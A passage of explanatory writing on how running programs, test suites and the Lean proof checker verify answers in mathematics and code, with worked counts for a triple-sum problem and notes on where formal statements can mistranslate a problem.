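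Running a program can settle some mathematics problems as well. For Problem 11, a short program can try all 45,451 triples of nonnegative integers that sum to 300 and count those that satisfy the second condition. It returns 601, and would even if all 200 samples had given 1 as their answer.

Passing a test shows only that the program is right on that input. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests will miss it 37% of the time. Testing every input removes this uncertainty but is rarely feasible outside small problems like this one.

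The test may also be wrong or stricter than the task. In the earlier example of programs that average a list, the task did not specify what to do with an empty list. A test that requires 0 would reject two acceptable programs that return something else. If a language model writes both the program and the expected outputs, the same misunderstanding can affect both and let a wrong program pass.

### What a proof checker settles

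A proof checker can verify a proof that covers infinitely many cases at once. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, even if many other attempts failed. The checker can therefore separate sound proofs from flawed ones that reach the same conclusion, which voting cannot do. But a rejected proof does not show that the statement is false.

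AI systems now prove major results this way. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used one to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

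Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone translating Problem 11 into Lean writes "positive" where the problem has "nonnegative", the six orderings of (0, 100, 200) no longer count, and the correct number becomes 595. Lean would accept a valid proof of 595, even though this is not the answer to the original problem. A formula copied from paper may also change its meaning because of Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

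Someone therefore still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original problem. This is easier than checking every step of the proof, because the statement and definitions are usually much shorter. A second model can help, but it may misread the problem in the same way as the first.
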